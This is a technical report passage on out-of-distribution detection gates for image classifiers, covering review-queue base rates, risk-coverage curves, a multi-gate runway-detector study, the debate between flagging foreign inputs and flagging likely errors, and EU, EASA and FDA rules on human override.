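The probability q that an input is OOD depends partly on how common OOD inputs are. If they make up 0.5% of the stream, q reaches 3.8% only for an image that is about eight times as likely among OOD inputs as among valid ones. Estimating that ratio requires some knowledge of the OOD inputs, which valid data can't supply. Ignoring q can lead to both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs a case where Chow's rule, which uses only the probabilities of the known classes,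 accepts every input that the optimal rule rejects. In another case, all the known labels are equally likely, so Chow's rule rejects every input while the optimal rule accepts every input.

### Base rates and the review queue

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 0.5% of them are OOD. The gate wrongly flags 5% of valid inputs and misses 60% of OOD inputs. That miss rate is realistic, since several confidence scores had an FPR@95 above 60% on ImageNet.

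| | OOD | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 498 | 518 |
| Passed | 30 | 9,452 | 9,482 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 26 flagged inputs is OOD. In a test where half the inputs were OOD, 89% of the same gate's flags would be correct.

At two minutes per review, the queue takes 17 hours of staff time, or 52 minutes for each OOD input found. Setting the threshold to flag fewer inputs shortens the queue but lets more OOD inputs through. If in-distribution and OOD scores are both normally distributed with equal spread, reducing the false alarm rate to 1% cuts the queue to about 108 inputs and raises the number of OOD inputs let through from 30 to 41.

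The reviewer also has to recognise the OOD inputs in the queue. A reviewer who recognises 90% of them finds 18 of the original 50, while one who has started to click through the queue and recognises only half finds 10. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. How far attention falls will depend on the workplace, but a hospital can measure it by adding known knee films to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

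An operator could also record the override rate, the share of flagged inputs that reviewers release. A high rate may mean that the reviewers are careless, or that they are right and OOD inputs are rare. In the example, reviewers who made no mistakes would release 498 of the 518 flagged inputs, an override rate of 96%.

Neither figure measures the OOD inputs that the gate missed. Finding those requires checking inputs that passed, and OOD inputs are even rarer among them. A random sample of 300 passed inputs would contain about one OOD input on average, and none 39% of the time.

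Staff may not need to review every flagged film. If the X-ray request names the body part, a program can compare that body part with the one recognised by a separate network. Staff would then review only the films where the two disagree or the gate's score is very high. The hospital would have to test this second check too, since every OOD film it clears becomes a miss.

### Risk-coverage curves

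A gate can accurately detect out-of-distribution inputs and still do little to improve the system's decisions. Researchers use two quantities to evaluate those decisions.

- Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the system acts.
- Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on accepted inputs (risk) against the share of inputs accepted (coverage) as the threshold moves. Suppose a system ranks five inputs from most to least familiar, and its labels for them are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting only the first two gives 40% coverage and no errors, while accepting all five gives 100% coverage and a 40% error rate.

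| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Selective risk with an ideal ranking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% |

The average height of the curve, called AURC, summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Here it is 0.197, compared with 0.130 for a ranking that puts both errors last. Even the ideal ranking doesn't reach 0, because at full coverage the system makes all of the model's errors. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) notes that either a more accurate model or a better ranking can therefore lower AURC. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) treats this as a drawback when comparing detectors. An ensemble usually classifies better than a single model, so its curve may be lower even if it is no better at detecting its own errors.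 A hospital choosing a complete system would want to count both effects.

The gate from the base-rate example does poorly by this measure. Suppose the model is also wrong on 5% of valid inputs, and the gate's false alarms are unrelated to those errors. The gate then reduces the share of the system's decisions that are wrong from 5.5% to 5.3%, while lowering coverage to 94.8%.

A gate that targets likely errors can greatly reduce the error rate among accepted inputs on ordinary data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that mislabelled 7.1% of the test images, then compared scores for deciding which labels to accept. The goal was to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images, using 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold. With entropy as the score, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images and mislabelled 2.05% of those it accepted. Adding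 a feature distance to the confidence scores reduced the share accepted to 80.6% without lowering the error rate.

The observed risk was well below 5% because the guarantee is conservative. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, and required all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence. At that standard, certifying a threshold at 5% risk requires at least 171 accepted calibration images, even with no errors among them. For one threshold chosen in advance, 59 would be enough. With only 250 calibration images, no threshold on the distance alone, or on the distance combined with the confidence scores, could be certified.

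Gogulapati used one training run and clean images from a single data set, so the experiment doesn't test foreign inputs at all.

### Three gates on a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a whole system, consisting of a network with three gates around it. The network had to find the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft.

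1. An envelope check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path for which they had designed the system.
2. An input check compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images.
3. A feature check compared the network's internal features with those from training images where it had found the runway correctly.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues report the first three columns below as shares of all images. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

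| Gates | Wrong, passed | Wrong, flagged | Correct, flagged | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Envelope | 15.6% | 4.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Input | 16.1% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 16.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| Envelope and feature | 12.7% | 7.4% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 9.7% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

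Together, the three gates stop about half of the images with wrong results, but they also flag 41% of all images. Dario and colleagues emphasise the first figure as a sign that the gates complement each other. Flagging 41% of images at random would have left wrong results on 12.0% of all images, only slightly more than the 10.5% that remained with the gates. Adding the input check to the other two gates reduced coverage from 72.3% to 59.2% and did not lower the selective risk.

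Which column matters depends on the fallback. A flag does little harm if the pilot can always land without the system, and having fewer wrong results is then a gain. But if the aircraft relies on the system, losing two images in five is a serious problem. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The test images had few obvious faults, which put the input check at a disadvantage. In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and other damage to the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The input check flagged all of these errors, while the feature check left 76.9% of all images wrong and unflagged. Under the lightest noise, the network was still right on 68.1% of images, but the input check flagged nearly all of those too.

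### Foreign inputs or wrong outputs

Those results bear on a dispute about what a gate should flag. Guérin and colleagues argue for out-of-model-scope detection, which flags the inputs the model will get wrong, whether or not they are out of distribution. They see OOD detection as only a proxy for this, based on the assumption that a model is right on inputs like its training data and wrong on all others. Errors are also easier to define than OOD inputs, since anyone with labelled test data can count them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same target for this reason.

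Which detector looks best depends on whether detectors are scored on catching the model's errors or on finding out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in 54 tests that included new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. A detector that draws boxes around the features of the training images clearly caught the largest share of the model's errors, but it did not stand out at finding out-of-distribution inputs.

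A detector meant to find errors shouldn't count training images that the model gets wrong as normal. Removing them before drawing the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with no loss of precision at two decimal places. The gain was consistent across the tests.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a similar case and use AURC to compare methods from several research fields. None of the methods they took from the literature beat the simple softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-100 images.

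| Test images | AURC × 1,000, softmax | AURC × 1,000, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary valid images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of a known class | 70.0 | 158 |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Softmax performs better on datasets where the known labels still apply, while the Mahalanobis distance, a typical OOD score, performs better on two of the three datasets with new classes. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on which failures an operator expects. When an input belongs to a new class, detecting that it is out of distribution is the same as detecting an error, because every label the model can give is wrong.

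Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding affects such comparisons. When a model is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their ranking. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. A team that finds softmax performs poorly should check for this rounding before replacing it.

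There are good reasons to keep foreignness as a target. An error count covers only the kinds of input in the labelled test, but the inputs that most worry an operator are often ones nobody has labelled. A detector of likely errors also usually relies on the model's own signals, which can fail along with the model, as the runway network's features did under heavy noise. Li and colleagues' objection to confidence scores applies here too.

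Hodge and colleagues add an argument about responsibility. They agree that an OOD input isn't necessarily unsafe, but the developer's safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use) covers only the conditions the developer designed the system for. A correct answer outside those conditions may be luck, and nobody has shown that the next one will be correct too.

The two targets conflict only over inputs such as the lightly noisy runway images, which look unfamiliar but are mostly handled well by the model. Flagging them is a reasonable precaution when a person can easily take over, but when a flag means stopping a vehicle, it makes more sense to widen the envelope after further tests. An operator who needs both protections can use separate scores for the two targets, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes.

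### Binding duties and guidance

Once the EU AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems apply, the people who oversee such a system must legally be able to disregard or override its output. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a loan office would need a working way to send the model's decisions to a person for review. The Act doesn't set a false-alarm or miss rate for an OOD gate.

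EASA's 2024 text on detecting OOD inputs in aviation and the University of York's advice on vehicles that leave their operational design domain are guidance, not law. The UN's 2026 rules for driverless systems are regulations for manufacturers.

In the United States, the FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* programme develops tools for monitoring AI-enabled medical devices after they reach the market, and lists detecting OOD inputs as a research project. The FDA explains that unfamiliar data can lead to unexpected outputs, but because this is a research programme, it places no duty on manufacturers.

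Hodge and colleagues want a standard that defines how to measure and validate OOD detection in autonomous systems. They argue that in safety-critical uses, a low miss rate matters more than a high AUROC, although false alarms still need a limit. They also object to treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious accidents. A developer would have to show how the detector's errors affect the whole system, including whatever takes over after an input is flagged.

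The experiments with runway images and photographs provide some of the evidence needed, because they count wrong decisions and lost availability. But they used stored images and no one reviewed the flags, so they can't show how often a gate in daily use would flag inputs or how often people would override those flags. An operator would have to log both rates on site, along with the reason for each override and the results of checks on inputs that passed.
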